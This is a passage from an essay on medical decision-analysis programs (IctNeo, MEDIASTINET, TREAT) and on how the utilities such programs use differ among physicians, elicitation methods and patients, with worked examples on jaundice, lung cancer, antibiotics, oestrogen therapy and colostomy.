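| Separation | 0.031 | 0.19 |
| Risks of the hospital stay | 0.181 | 0.62 |
| Injury | 0.109 | 0.47 |

Parents influenced how the program measured separation, but the doctors chose its weight and made it the smallest. They may have been right, since most parents would put the baby's health first.

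The other weights are harder to defend. By this function, the highest cost is as bad as the worst injuries, and the worst separation is as bad as a 40% chance of the worst injuries (0.19 ÷ 0.47). If the worst level of injury includes brain damage, few parents or doctors would accept either exchange. The doctors probably didn't mean to accept them. They answered questions about babies for whom nearly everything had gone wrong, and the formula applied their answers to ordinary babies, who mostly do well. Asking the doctors and parents whether they accepted these exchanges would have been a simple check. An analyst can change the weights and rerun the program, and its advice about sending a baby home could change a lot. If the loss from the worst injuries were doubled, avoiding a given separation would justify only half as much risk of them.

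Gómez, Bielza and colleagues (2007), in *A Graphical Decision-Theoretic Model for Neonatal Jaundice*, compared the program's proposals with real cases and found that less experienced doctors tended to treat babies for longer than experts would. They credit the work with profoundly changing practice at the hospital, which had performed no exchange transfusions for three years and was keeping babies for less time.

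This shows how practice changed after the project, but the hospital had no comparison group. The doctors also told the team that building the model had made them see jaundice as a much harder problem than they had thought, which might have made them more careful regardless of the program's advice. Opinion elsewhere was moving the same way, and the builders cite a 1992 article by Newman and Maisels that recommended "a kinder, gentler approach". The utility function rewards shorter stays because going home early reduces cost, separation and the risks of hospital. Whether shorter stays were good for babies depends on the fourth group, injury, and brain damage from jaundice is so rare that a single hospital could easily miss a small increase.

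### Lung cancer and the price of a year of life

Doctors treating a patient with non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind, need to know whether it has reached the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. Surgery offers the best chance if it hasn't, but usually does little good if it has. *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging* (Luque, Díez and Disdier, 2016) describes MEDIASTINET, an influence diagram for deciding which tests to perform after a CT scan and which treatment to choose based on the results.

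They measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health and a year in poorer health counts for less. They also included money, through a quantity called the net health benefit:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − cost ÷ λ

The parameter λ is the amount the decision maker will pay for one QALY. The team set it at €30,000, an estimate for Spain's public health system, and named the Spanish Ministry of Health as the primary decision maker. Most of the other numbers came from the medical literature. Carlos Disdier, a lung specialist and co-author, advised on the structure.

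The choice of λ changed the tests a patient would receive.

| CT scan result | Tests if cost is ignored | Tests at €30,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests cancer in the nodes | Needle biopsy through the airway wall, plus ultrasound probes through the airway and the gullet | Needle biopsy, then the airway ultrasound only if the biopsy is negative |
| Suggests no cancer in the nodes | PET scan, plus both ultrasound probes | Airway ultrasound only |

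If cost is ignored, the model also recommends a mediastinoscopy, a surgical examination of the nodes, for some patients with conflicting results. For a patient with a negative CT scan, leaving out the PET scan and the second probe saves €1,910, which at €30,000 per QALY is equivalent to about 23 days of healthy life. Roughly speaking, the model drops these tests because their expected benefit for the average patient is smaller than that. A patient who pays nothing for the tests would want them if they added any healthy life at all. The ministry's preferences and the patient's therefore lead to different advice, even when both accept every medical figure in the model.

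The treatment decision depends on the QALYs. This table lists the average QALYs for survivors of each treatment, multiplied by the chance of surviving the treatment itself.

| | Nodes free of cancer | Cancer in the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 5.75 × 0.978 = 5.62 | 1.17 × 0.96 = 1.12 |
| Chemotherapy with radiotherapy | 2.64 × 0.98 = 2.59 | 1.25 × 0.98 = 1.23 |
| Better treatment | Surgery, by 3.04 | Chemotherapy with radiotherapy, by 0.10 |

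If cost is ignored, chemotherapy with radiotherapy has a higher expected utility than surgery only when the probability of cancer in the nodes is above 3.04 ÷ (3.04 + 0.10), or about 97%. This treatment threshold is so high because withholding surgery from someone who could benefit loses far more utility than operating on someone who can't.

The advantage of 0.10 is fragile. The team gave 1.17 a range of 0.78 to 1.56, and 1.25 a range of 0.86 to 1.64. If surgery gave survivors with cancer in the nodes 1.30 QALYs instead of 1.17, it would be the better treatment for everyone, and no test would be worth doing on medical grounds. Luque and colleagues' sensitivity analysis found that, of all the uncertain numbers, these two utilities were the most likely to change the best strategy.

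They nevertheless conclude that the strategy is robust, and that only the accuracy of the airway ultrasound after a negative CT scan had a significant effect. Another of their analyses explains why. They calculated that if doctors knew any other number exactly, a patient would gain less than 0.01 QALYs on average, or less than four days of healthy life. When two treatments are almost equally good, a small change in a utility can reverse the advice, but the patient loses little by receiving the worse one.

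That reasoning applies to the average patient. Someone who would give up three months of healthy life to avoid major surgery doesn't consider the two treatments almost equal. The harms the model assigns to tests are also averages. It sets the harm of a mediastinoscopy at 0.000833 QALYs, about seven hours of healthy life, based on how often complications occur. Disdier said that the complications last only a month. The team had no data on their severity, so it assumed that every quality of life between 0 and 1 was equally likely during that month. The sensitivity analysis let the harm rise to about 14 hours, and the strategy didn't change. But the analysis covered only uncertainty about the average, and an individual patient might hate the prospect of the procedure as much as losing two weeks of healthy life.

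Luque and colleagues did not compare the model's recommendations with those of a panel of clinicians. They showed the results to Disdier, who agreed with the recommended treatments but would have repeated some tests in certain cases. He was surprised that the model recommended the needle biopsy after a positive CT scan, which differed from current practice. He thought lung specialists should discuss this use of the biopsy because it is cheap and could spare many patients an expensive ultrasound. He had helped to build the model, so his approval is weak evidence of its quality, and the team acknowledge that other experts might disagree. They published the model so that anyone who disagrees can enter different numbers. A doctor could also enter a patient's own numbers.

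### TREAT and the cost of a year on dialysis

Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before they know which bacterium is responsible. In 2000, Leibovici, Fishman and colleagues described a system for making this choice, later known as TREAT, in *A Causal Probabilistic Network for Optimal Treatment of Bacterial Infections*. They put the death rate from severe bacterial infections at about 30% and reported that appropriate treatment halves it. But about a third of patients received a drug that didn't suit the bacterium, and 20% received unnecessary drugs.

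TREAT uses a Bayesian network to estimate the site of the infection, the likely bacteria and the chance that each of 26 antibiotics, alone or in pairs, will work against them. A drug's coverage is the share of infections in which it works. The estimates came from the team's records of thousands of patients in Israel and Denmark and from published studies. Zalounina, Andreassen and colleagues adapted the system to four European hospitals because the common bacteria and their resistance to drugs vary from place to place.

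The utility has two parts:

net gain = value of the life-years gained − cost of the antibiotic

The program estimates how long the patient would live if the infection were cured, using age, other illnesses and general fitness. It assumes that a drug that works multiplies the odds of surviving 30 days by 1.6. The costs include the price of the drug, its side effects and its contribution to future resistance. To subtract these costs from the expected gain in life, the team valued a year of life at $55,000, the cost of keeping a patient with kidney failure on dialysis for a year. They called this a common assumption in medicine.

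Nobody elicited these utilities from patients. Doctors have to decide within about an hour, often for someone with a high fever, so interviewing each patient at length, as some systems do, would have been impractical. The dialysis figure reflects what health services had been willing to spend and is not specific to infections.

At TREAT's value of $55,000 for a year of life, the life of someone with ten years to live is worth $550,000, or $0.55 per micromort. Nathwani would have paid $20 per micromort. Even the lowest figure that the Administrative Conference took from reviews of the research, $1.6 million, is almost three times $550,000. TREAT therefore gives a small reduction in a patient's risk of death much less weight against money and future resistance than many people would give it for themselves.

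Leibovici and his colleagues tested TREAT in a randomised trial. *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* (Leibovici, Kariv and Paul, 2013) reports that the system significantly increased the share of patients who received an appropriate drug, shortened hospital stays and reduced the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria and so encourage resistance in all of them. The trial was too small to show whether TREAT reduced deaths within a month. Better probabilities may explain much of the benefit, since an earlier program from the same group had already halved the number of inappropriate treatments by estimating which bacterium was responsible.

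A Danish test of TREAT shows the effect of the utilities more clearly. *Evaluation of the decision support system for antimicrobial treatment* (2014) compared the system's advice on an acute medical ward with physicians' prescriptions and local guidelines.

| | TREAT compared with guidelines | TREAT compared with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Lower (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.069) |
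| Direct costs | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Cost in future resistance | Lower (p < 0.001) | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.247) |

Compared with the guidelines, TREAT's drug choices were less likely to work for the present patient but did less to reduce the drugs' future usefulness, which is the trade-off its utility function encodes. The researchers found no differences in length of hospital stay or in deaths within 30 days, but detecting a small rise in deaths on a single ward would take a great many patients. The comparison with physicians on coverage is also uncertain, because the difference narrowly missed significance.

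### Present patients and future patients

Unlike the other systems, TREAT includes a penalty for antibiotic resistance. This penalty mostly benefits people other than the patient, who will have infections later. Pathfinder's utilities concerned only the patient, even though a pathologist supplied them.

An example shows how the charge can change the advice. Apart from the odds of 1.6 and the $55,000, its numbers are invented. Patients C and D have the same infection, and each has a 70% chance of surviving 30 days without an effective drug and about a 79% chance with one. A narrow-spectrum antibiotic would work in 85% of such infections and a broad-spectrum one in 95%. Choosing the broad drug therefore raises the chance of survival by 0.10 × 0.0887, or about 0.9 percentage points.

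If they survive, C can expect to live ten years and D, who has advanced heart failure, one year. The broad drug's extra benefit is worth 0.00887 × 10 × $55,000, or about $4,880, for C and about $488 for D. Suppose the drugs have the same price and side effects, so the only other difference between them is the charge for resistance.

| Extra charge for the broad drug's effect on resistance | Advice for C | Advice for D |
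|---|---|---|
| $0 | Broad | Broad |
| $1,000 | Broad | Narrow |
| $6,000 | Narrow | Narrow |

The patients' probabilities are the same in every row. The advice they receive depends on the charge, which neither of them had any say in, and on the value of a year of life. At Nathwani's $20 per micromort, an extra 0.9% chance of survival would be worth about $177,000 to either patient, and both would receive the broad drug in every row.

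The case for the charge begins with the effect of one patient's treatment on other patients. Leibovici and colleagues pointed out that bacteria resistant to almost all drugs were emerging, and that the last major new group of antibiotics had come into use more than a decade earlier. A program that considered only the patient being treated would have almost no reason to withhold a broad drug, because the resulting resistance would mostly harm others. Maximising each patient's expected utility separately could then leave all patients worse off. In the example, if routine use eventually cut the broad drug's coverage from 95% to below 85%, later patients would do worse with it than they would have done with the narrow drug.

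Patients could also accept the penalty for their own sake. Most people will need antibiotics more than once, and a person who didn't know when, or how ill they would be, might prefer a hospital that keeps its drugs effective. Doctors and guideline committees already reserve some antibiotics for the same reason, usually without saying how much risk to the present patient they consider acceptable. Stating that judgment as a number in a program lets others see and dispute it.

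The first objection is that the patient hasn't agreed to the exchange. Patients generally assume that their doctor is choosing the best drug for them, but a doctor who follows TREAT may unknowingly give them a slightly worse one. The argument about preferring a careful hospital doesn't fully answer this objection, because it works best for a person who will be ill many times, and D may never need an antibiotic again.

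The burden is also unequal because the benefit is counted in life-years, so a patient with little time left gives up the better drug at a much lower charge than a patient with many years ahead. In *Choosing wisely antibiotic treatment to reduce futile therapy*, Paul and Eliakim Raz argue that antibiotics near the end of life are sometimes futile and contribute to resistance. They developed a score that predicts whether an elderly patient will die within 30 days from causes other than infection, so that they could add it to TREAT and see how the advice changed. In TREAT's formula, a high probability of such a death reduces the expected life-years from curing the infection, so more patients would be treated as D is. This is reasonable where the drug can't help. But for someone who would live another few weeks and wants them, the program would value those weeks at about $1,000 each, and the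 patient might value them much more.

Finally, the penalty for resistance is poorly founded, because nobody can observe how many future infections a single course of treatment makes harder to cure. Whoever builds the program has to estimate both that number and how much weight to give it. An excessive penalty would be hard to detect because the program would merely seem cautious, whereas a mistaken life-expectancy estimate will eventually show up in records of deaths.

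The objections are strongest when the charge for resistance is hidden. TREAT's designers planned to show the gain in life expectancy separately from the cost, which helps. But the cost combines side effects, which the patient suffers, with resistance, which mostly harms others, so a doctor can't tell how much the patient is giving up for other people. If side effects and resistance were shown separately, the hospital could set the resistance charge openly as a policy, without presenting it as the patient's preference, and the doctor could override it when the patient stands to lose too much.

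| System | Decision | Source of utilities | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney-failure program | Tests and treatment for 15 diseases | One kidney specialist, through lotteries | Same decisions as experts in about 90% of cases |
| IctNeo | Admission and treatment of newborns with jaundice | Three neonatologists, with parents helping to define two of the six parts | Less experienced doctors treated for longer than experts would |
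| MEDIASTINET | Tests and treatment for lung cancer | Published studies, and €30,000 per QALY for the Spanish health system | The pneumologist who helped build it agreed with the treatments but would repeat some tests |
| TREAT | Choice of antibiotic | Its builders, using life-years at $55,000 each and a charge for resistance | On a Danish ward, lower coverage than guidelines and no significant difference from physicians |

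## When physicians depart from their own stated utilities

Researchers can compare the decisions doctors make about patients with the decisions implied by the utilities those doctors supplied for a program. Gorry's kidney-failure program matched expert clinicians in about 90% of cases, which suggests that such utilities can predict what doctors do. For oestrogen treatment, however, doctors' stated utilities did not predict their decisions.

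### Oestrogen after the menopause

Oestrogen relieves hot flushes and helps prevent age-related fractures, but it raises the risk of endometrial cancer. In *Comparison of physicians' decisions regarding estrogen replacement therapy for menopausal women*, Elstein, Holzman and colleagues (1986) compared doctors' decisions about the treatment with those of a decision-analytic model that used the doctors' own estimates. The model moderately favoured treatment, but the doctors were reluctant to prescribe it.

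Holmes, Rovner and colleagues explained how they obtained utilities in their 1987 sequel, *Women's and Physicians' Utilities for Health Outcomes in Estrogen Replacement Therapy*. They interviewed 50 doctors in private practice in five Michigan cities, half of them gynaecologists and half family physicians. The decision tree had five options: no treatment, oestrogen alone for up to three years or for at least five, and oestrogen with progestin, a second hormone, for the same periods. The outcomes it covered were symptoms, hip fractures and endometrial cancer.

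For each kind of outcome, the interviewer described four levels of severity. The doctors ranked them, and the interviewer set the best at 1 and the worst at 0. Standard gambles between the best and the worst gave the utilities of the middle two. Because this produced three separate scales, the doctors also ranked cancer, fractures and symptoms by importance and said how many times more important each was than the one below it. The team converted these answers into weights that add up to 1.

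The model preferred treatment largely because fractures are so common. About 210,000 Americans broke a hip each year and 18% of them died, or roughly 38,000 people, while endometrial cancer killed about 3,000 women a year. Holmes and colleagues report that the doctors' reluctance might come from their utilities, and that wrong probabilities did not explain it.

Those utilities weren't the doctors' own preferences, however. The interviewer asked them to judge how "most 50-year-old women in your community" would rate each outcome. A doctor could therefore believe that most women would accept the cancer risk and still be unwilling to prescribe the drug. That decision would conflict with the stated utilities, but the doctor would not be inconsistent, because the decision also reflects the doctor's own preferences.

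### What the doctors' numbers imply

The last column of this table puts the doctors' average answers on a single scale by multiplying each outcome's loss of utility by the weight of its category. These products are approximate, because multiplying each doctor's own answers would give slightly different results.

| Outcome | Utility within its category | Weight of the category | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
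| Early cancer, cured by removing the womb | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.042 |
| Cancer that returns after surgery | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.130 |
| Mild symptoms for one year | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.054 |
| Severe symptoms for three years | 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Hip fracture at 65, repaired well | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.027 |
| Hip fracture at 65, death during surgery | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.171 |

On these numbers, three years of severe hot flushes are more than twice as bad as a cancer that returns after surgery, and worse than dying at 65 instead of 75. A year of mild flushes is worse than an early cancer that causes a woman to lose her womb. Hardly any doctor would accept these comparisons.

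The importance question probably caused the trouble. The team asked the doctors how much more important one category was than another without saying how severe the symptoms or the fracture would be. A doctor whose patients complain of flushes could reasonably call symptoms important without meaning that the worst flushes are worse than an early death. The team could have avoided this by asking the doctors to compare the worst outcome in each category directly.

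This weakens the evidence that the doctors were irrational. A model that uses these weights will recommend oestrogen to nearly every woman with severe symptoms, and a doctor who hesitates will seem to be ignoring their own values. But the hesitation may reflect those values better than the weights do. The weights can't explain the whole gap, though, because fractures had the smallest weight and still accounted for much of treatment's advantage in the model.

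### Doctors as the source of error

The Pathfinder team built their program to avoid copying experts' errors, and they would expect a gap between physicians' stated utilities and their decisions. They hold that physicians' utilities and probabilities are sound but that physicians combine them incorrectly.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron identified mistakes that could produce this kind of reluctance. His *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994) describes experiments in which people imagined that their child had a 10-in-10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill. Anyone who cares only about the child's survival should accept a vaccine with any risk below 10 in 10,000. Most people wanted a much safer one, and those who were reluctant would tolerate an average risk of only about 5 in 10,000. A parent who refuses a vaccine with a risk of 6 in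 10,000 adds 4 in 10,000, or 400 micromorts, to the child's risk of death.

Psychologists call this omission bias, a greater concern about harm from acting than about equal or larger harm from doing nothing. Some participants said they would be more responsible for a death from the vaccine than for a death from flu. The bias largely disappeared after Baron gave people an argument based on the Golden Rule, which asks what they would want if they were the one at risk. If people abandon a preference once they have thought about it, there is good reason to call it a mistake.

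A survey of 328 specialists looked for similar biases in doctors. By the time of *Attitudes of obstetricians and gynecologists toward hormone replacement therapy*, in 1998, most of them strongly favoured the treatment, but they still showed omission bias and three others:

- proportionality bias, which is attention to how many times a risk rises instead of to how many people it affects
- naturalness bias, a preference for whatever is natural
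- avoidance of options about which information is missing

Proportionality bias fits the oestrogen decision well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug raises the risk of one disease from 1 to 5 in 1,000 and lowers the risk of an equally serious one from 100 to 60 in 1,000. The drug harms 4 people in 1,000 and spares 40, but it looks dangerous because the first risk grows fivefold while the second falls by less than half.

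Doctors who showed proportionality or naturalness bias had less favourable attitudes to hormone replacement therapy, and omission bias was weakly linked to such attitudes too. A survey can't show that the biases caused the attitudes, since a doctor who already distrusts a drug may also be quick to call it unnatural. Baron claimed that some physicians may not prescribe the hormones even when they probably should (Penn Today, *Doctor bias plays role in prescribing hormone replacement therapy*, 1998).

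### What the utilities may leave out

The gap could also arise because doctors care about something that the utilities don't include. Patient A from the first section minds needless treatment for Hodgkin's disease very little (a loss of 0.01) and so has a low treatment threshold. Suppose that A's doctor would feel responsible for harming a healthy person with chemotherapy, and that this feeling adds 0.03 to the loss. The doctor's threshold is then about 0.167, the same as patient B's, so at a probability of 0.1 the doctor will advise A to wait. An observer who saw only the doctor's decisions couldn't tell whether they came from the patient's dread of chemotherapy or the doctor's dread of causing harm.

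Regret works in a similar way, but it can lead a doctor either to treat too readily after missing a cancer or to hold back after harming a healthy patient.

Liability adds a loss that falls on the doctor alone. Fear of a lawsuit can be a rational reason for a doctor not to act, even though this does nothing for the patient. *The Decision-Analytic Approach to Medical Malpractice Law* cites a report that even psychiatrists adopt rules meant to keep their practice legally defensible. The paper adds that malpractice law works from hindsight, because a case begins only after a patient has been harmed. Doctors may therefore expect to be judged by the outcome as well as by whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

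Whether these concerns belong in the utilities depends on whom the advice is for. They matter to the doctor, so a model of what doctors do has to include them. But a patient who asks which option is better for them has no reason to want the doctor's regret or legal risk in the answer. Heckerman took this position when he asked Nathwani to set aside embarrassment and lawsuits. A program built on this principle will, as intended, disagree with doctors who protect themselves.

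Responsibility for harm caused by acting is harder to dismiss, because some patients care about it too. Baron allows that a distinction between acting and not acting is legitimate if it matters to the person affected. For example, a patient might want doctors to withhold life-sustaining treatment but not to actively end their life. A woman might likewise mind a cancer caused by a pill more than a fracture caused by age. If she does, the difference belongs in her utilities, and her doctor should ask her about it rather than assume she feels the same way the doctor does.

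The oestrogen model's tree also had no branch for heart disease or breast cancer, because their relationship to oestrogen was not well established in 1987, as Holmes and colleagues note. In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, the first trial to compare hormone treatment with a placebo in healthy women, reported more cardiovascular events and more breast cancer among those who took the hormones, according to *Hormone replacement therapy* (2003). The treated group had 38 cases of invasive breast cancer per 10,000 women per year, and the placebo group had 30. The treated women had fewer hip fractures and colorectal cancers, and total deaths were about the same in both groups.

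The trial makes the survey's fourth bias look less like a bias. It doesn't prove that the reluctant doctors of the 1980s reasoned well, since they couldn't have known its results and it tested only one combination of hormones. But avoiding a drug because information is missing is sensible if that information could reveal a serious harm, particularly when healthy people would take the drug for years. A decision tree leaves out this reason for caution if it gives unknown harms zero probability.

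### How to tell the explanations apart

One way to test whether people depart from decision theory because they miscalculate is to show them the answer it recommends and see whether they accept it. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, compare this with arithmetic. Few people can multiply 3.4578 by 4,678 in their heads, but they accept the result from a calculator. Physicians who only miscalculate should likewise accept a correct treatment threshold, so those who still depart from it probably care about something the calculation omits.

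The team gave six short cases to 41 people, all but two of them practising physicians. Three cases concerned a possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and three a possible relapse of acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The ratio of benefit to harm was low, intermediate or high. The cases included published figures for benefits and harms, and before the first case of each disease the participants read that they should treat if the probability of disease exceeded a stated value. They also rated on two sliding scales how much they would regret failing to give a beneficial treatment and giving a harmful, unnecessary one.

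The physicians broadly behaved as the threshold model predicts, with fewer of them treating as the threshold rose. The team then calculated three thresholds for each person and checked which one best matched the decisions:

- expected utility: the usual treatment threshold, calculated from the published benefit and harm
- regret: the same formula, with the physician's regret at failing to help and at harming needlessly in place of the benefit and harm
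- dual processing: a mixture of the two, based on the idea that quick, emotional judgment and slow calculation both affect a decision

The odds that a decision matched the regret threshold were 1.49 times the odds that it matched the expected utility threshold, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Decisions matched the dual-processing threshold significantly more often than either, with odds about 2.6 times those for expected utility and 1.75 times those for regret. The abstract swaps these last two ratios, as their confidence intervals show.

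This is evidence against simple miscalculation, because the physicians had read the recommended threshold. It is weaker evidence against expected utility, because the regret threshold differs only in the source of its numbers. The physicians may have weighed benefits and harms by their own values instead of the published figures, which decision theory allows. Gorry had found something similar when a program that used one specialist's judgments agreed with that specialist more closely than a colleague did. The dual-processing threshold also had an advantage, because it used both sets of numbers and weighted them according to each physician's own answers.

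A stronger test would change who bears the consequences. Researchers could give doctors the same case twice, once with a guarantee against lawsuits, and see whether the gap narrows. They could also ask doctors to choose for themselves, as Clancy, Cebul and Williams did in a 1988 randomised trial in which physicians received a decision analysis of their own hepatitis B vaccination. Doctors deciding about their own care have no fear of being sued and no one else to harm, so responsibility to others can't explain any reluctance that remains. If the error explanation is right, the analysis should change their decisions. But any letter about a vaccine also serves as a reminder, so such a trial needs a group that receives information without the analysis.

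### Different questions, different utilities

All these tests assume that a doctor has one set of utilities to depart from, but people's answers depend on how their utilities are elicited. Three methods are common. With a rating scale, people place a health state on a line between death and full health. With a time trade-off, they say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in the state. The third method is the standard gamble, which Nathwani answered for Pathfinder's most serious outcomes. Researchers usually find that the standard gamble gives the highest values and the rating scale the lowest.

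In this example, which uses invented answers, a person with severe arthritis could have an operation that cures 90% of patients and kills the other 10%. The operation has an expected utility of 0.90.

| Method | Answer | Utility of arthritis | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 70 on a line from 0 to 100 | 0.70 | Operate |
| Time trade-off | 17 healthy years are as good as 20 with arthritis | 0.85 | Operate |
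| Standard gamble | Would accept a risk of at most 8% | 0.92 | Don't operate |

Rating scales, time trade-offs and standard gambles give different utilities because they involve different sacrifices, and rating scales involve none. In a time trade-off, people give up years at the end of life, which many value less than the years just ahead. In a standard gamble, their answers also depend on how they feel about risk. Decision theorists prefer the standard gamble because the proof behind expected utility is about choices between gambles, but that doesn't make people's answers to gambles consistent.

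In an example from Baron, most people prefer a 0.20 chance of $45 to a 0.25 chance of $30. But if they have a 0.25 chance of reaching a second stage, where they can choose between $30 for certain and a 0.80 chance of $45, most say they would take the $30. The two choices offer the same overall chances, because 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. People seem to give extra weight to an outcome that looks certain. In a standard gamble, people also choose between a certain outcome (the health state) and a lottery, so they may accept too little risk to escape that state. This would make the state look better than it is to them.

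Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, found further problems with earlier work that used 50–50 lotteries to measure how lung-cancer patients valued their remaining years. They suspected that the answers would change if the bad outcome were death in a week instead of immediate death. A patient whose religion forbids suicide might refuse any gamble on immediate death, and would then seem more afraid of risk than they are. Another might consider a quick death in surgery a good way to die, but a question about years of life gives them no way to express that.

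Wording alone can change which treatment people choose. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Some read that 90 of 100 people survive surgery and 34 are alive after five years, compared with 100 and 22 for radiotherapy. Others read the same figures as deaths, with 10 dying during surgery and 66 within five years, compared with none and 78 for radiotherapy. Radiotherapy was chosen by 18% of those who read the survival figures and 44% of those who read the death figures. The physicians were affected too, so medical training offers little protection against this effect.

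When people choose differently depending on how the same outcomes and probabilities are worded, no single set of utilities can account for both choices. A program built from answers to one wording would disagree with many of the same people under another, and an observer might mistake this for a lapse by the doctor or a hidden concern about liability. To rule out wording as the explanation, researchers would have to elicit the utilities in at least two ways and count a departure only when the doctor's decision conflicts with both sets.

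Bursztajn and Hamm doubted that the methods could ever be made consistent. They recommended using several and comparing the results with the clinician's intuitive judgment of what the patient wants. They also quoted a warning that analytical errors can be catastrophic, while intuitive ones rarely are. An intuitive check would catch an analytical error like the oestrogen weights, in which hot flushes counted as worse than an early death.

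The doctors had been guessing what women wanted, so Elstein's team presented the same scenarios to 49 women.

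## How far patients' utilities differ from physicians'

Asking women can check a doctor's guess about what they want, but their answers may depend on whether they have experienced the outcome. A woman who has never broken a hip has to imagine it, just as her doctor does, and a woman who has broken one may value it differently from either of them. Anyone comparing doctors with patients therefore has to decide which patients to ask, and a study of rectal cancer shows how much that choice affects the results.

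### Five groups value a colostomy

Some patients with cancer of the rectum, the last part of the bowel, have an operation that leaves them with a colostomy. This is an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Radiotherapy can sometimes avoid it. Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990), in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?*, wrote and validated a description of a colostomy and its effects on daily life, then asked five groups to value it:

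- patients who had had the operation and were living with a colostomy
- patients who had had radiotherapy and had no colostomy
- physicians and surgeons who specialised in the disease
- two groups of healthy people, none of them health professionals

The team used a standard gamble, a category rating and a questionnaire about treatment choices. The groups' answers differed substantially. Patients with colostomies and physicians generally gave significantly higher utilities than patients without colostomies.

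*Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation of colorectal cancer* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016) lists standard gamble utilities for a colostomy of 0.915 from people who had one and 0.804 from people who didn't. People with a colostomy would therefore accept a risk of death of at most 8.5% to be rid of it, while people who had only read about it would accept up to 19.6% to avoid it. The elicitation method also matters, as it does for other conditions. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* gives average colostomy values of 0.64 for rating scales and 0.86 for standard gambles, a gap twice as wide as the one between the two groups.

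Pathfinder's builders got their utilities by questioning a specialist. A team that did the same for colostomy would have got utilities close to those of patients living with one. But people deciding whether to have the operation do not have a colostomy yet, and the people most like them, who had the same disease but no colostomy, disagreed with the specialists.

### Where the better treatment switches

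Boyd and colleagues put the utilities into a simplified choice between surgery with a colostomy and radiotherapy without one, and found that the differences substantially changed the expected value of the treatments. Invented cure rates show how this can happen. Suppose that surgery cures 70% of patients and radiotherapy 60%, that patients who aren't cured soon die (a utility of 0), and that life after a cure without a colostomy has a utility of 1. If u is the utility of life with a colostomy, then:

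- expected utility of surgery = 0.70 × u
- expected utility of radiotherapy = 0.60 × 1 = 0.60

Surgery is better when u, the utility of life with a colostomy, is above 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.857, and the two groups of patients are on opposite sides of that threshold. Patient E, who values life with a colostomy at 0.915, should choose surgery, which has an expected utility of 0.6405 compared with 0.60 for radiotherapy. Patient F, who values it at 0.804, should choose radiotherapy, because the expected utility of surgery is only 0.5628.

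If a program gave E and F each other's advice, E would lose 0.0405 (40,500 micromorts) and F would lose 0.0372 (37,200 micromorts). The largest loss in any single case of Pathfinder's accuracy trial was 11,358 micromorts.

| Patients cured by radiotherapy | Colostomy utility at which the choice switches | Best for E (0.915) | Best for F (0.804) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.714 | Surgery | Surgery |
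| 60% | 0.857 | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
| 66% | 0.943 | Radiotherapy | Radiotherapy |

If surgery cures 70% of patients, E and F need different advice only when radiotherapy cures between about 56% and 64%. Outside that range, the builder would have reached the same recommendation by questioning either group or the specialists.

### The person who chooses and the person who adapts

E and F could be the same person before the operation and a few years after it. If so, the Pathfinder team's principle that the utilities should be the patient's doesn't determine which number to use.

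Patients seem to value a colostomy more highly once they have lived with one. Miles, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for treatment outcomes in rectal cancer*, surveyed 372 rectal cancer patients in England without a stoma (an opening such as a colostomy), 269 with one, and 204 people who had never had cancer. They used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two treatments that differ in several ways, and researchers infer how much each difference matters. Patients without a stoma would accept a 16.3 percentage point increase in the risk of the cancer returning to avoid one, and people who had never had cancer would accept 13.8. Whether a treatment led to a stoma made no significant difference to the choices of patients who already had one.

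The figure of 16.3 is an extrapolation, since the risks in the questions ranged only from 1 to 16 in 100. But the three groups valued a lower risk of recurrence equally, so they differed over the stoma itself. Major bowel dysfunction showed a similar pattern. People without cancer would accept it only if it cut the risk of recurrence by 7.8 points, whereas cancer patients without a stoma, about half of whom already had major bowel dysfunction, would accept it for a cut of 2.1 points.

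Experience may not explain the whole gap. These patients were not randomly assigned to their treatments, so those who ended up with a stoma may have minded the idea less to begin with. This effect is probably small, because the tumour's position often dictates the operation, and about two-thirds of rectal cancer patients in earlier research had left the choice to their surgeon. A bigger worry is that only 32% of invited patients took part, and people who are coping badly may be less inclined to answer a survey about it.

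Jeong and Cairns also list a time trade-off study by Smith that is harder to reconcile with the idea that experience reveals the true value. People living with a colostomy valued it at 0.84. People whose colostomies had been reversed also knew what it was like, but they valued it at 0.64, almost the same as the 0.63 given by members of the community. Perhaps they had too little time to adapt, or remember the worst of it. It's also possible that people make the best of a condition they can't be rid of, in a way they would not if they had a choice.

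Researchers have proposed several ways in which adaptation could raise a person's utility. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the arguments, includes these:

- Healthy people concentrate on what an illness takes away and overlook the parts of life it leaves alone.
- Ill people find that small frustrations bother them less than before.
- Some adopt a different idea of what health is.
- Some limit what makes them happy to what they can still achieve.

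The first is a mistake by healthy people and a good reason to distrust F's 0.804. The last is a reason to distrust E's 0.915, because a person can learn to expect less without being any better off. *Adaptation and illness severity* makes the related point that adapting changes a person's attitude to the new circumstance, not the circumstance itself.

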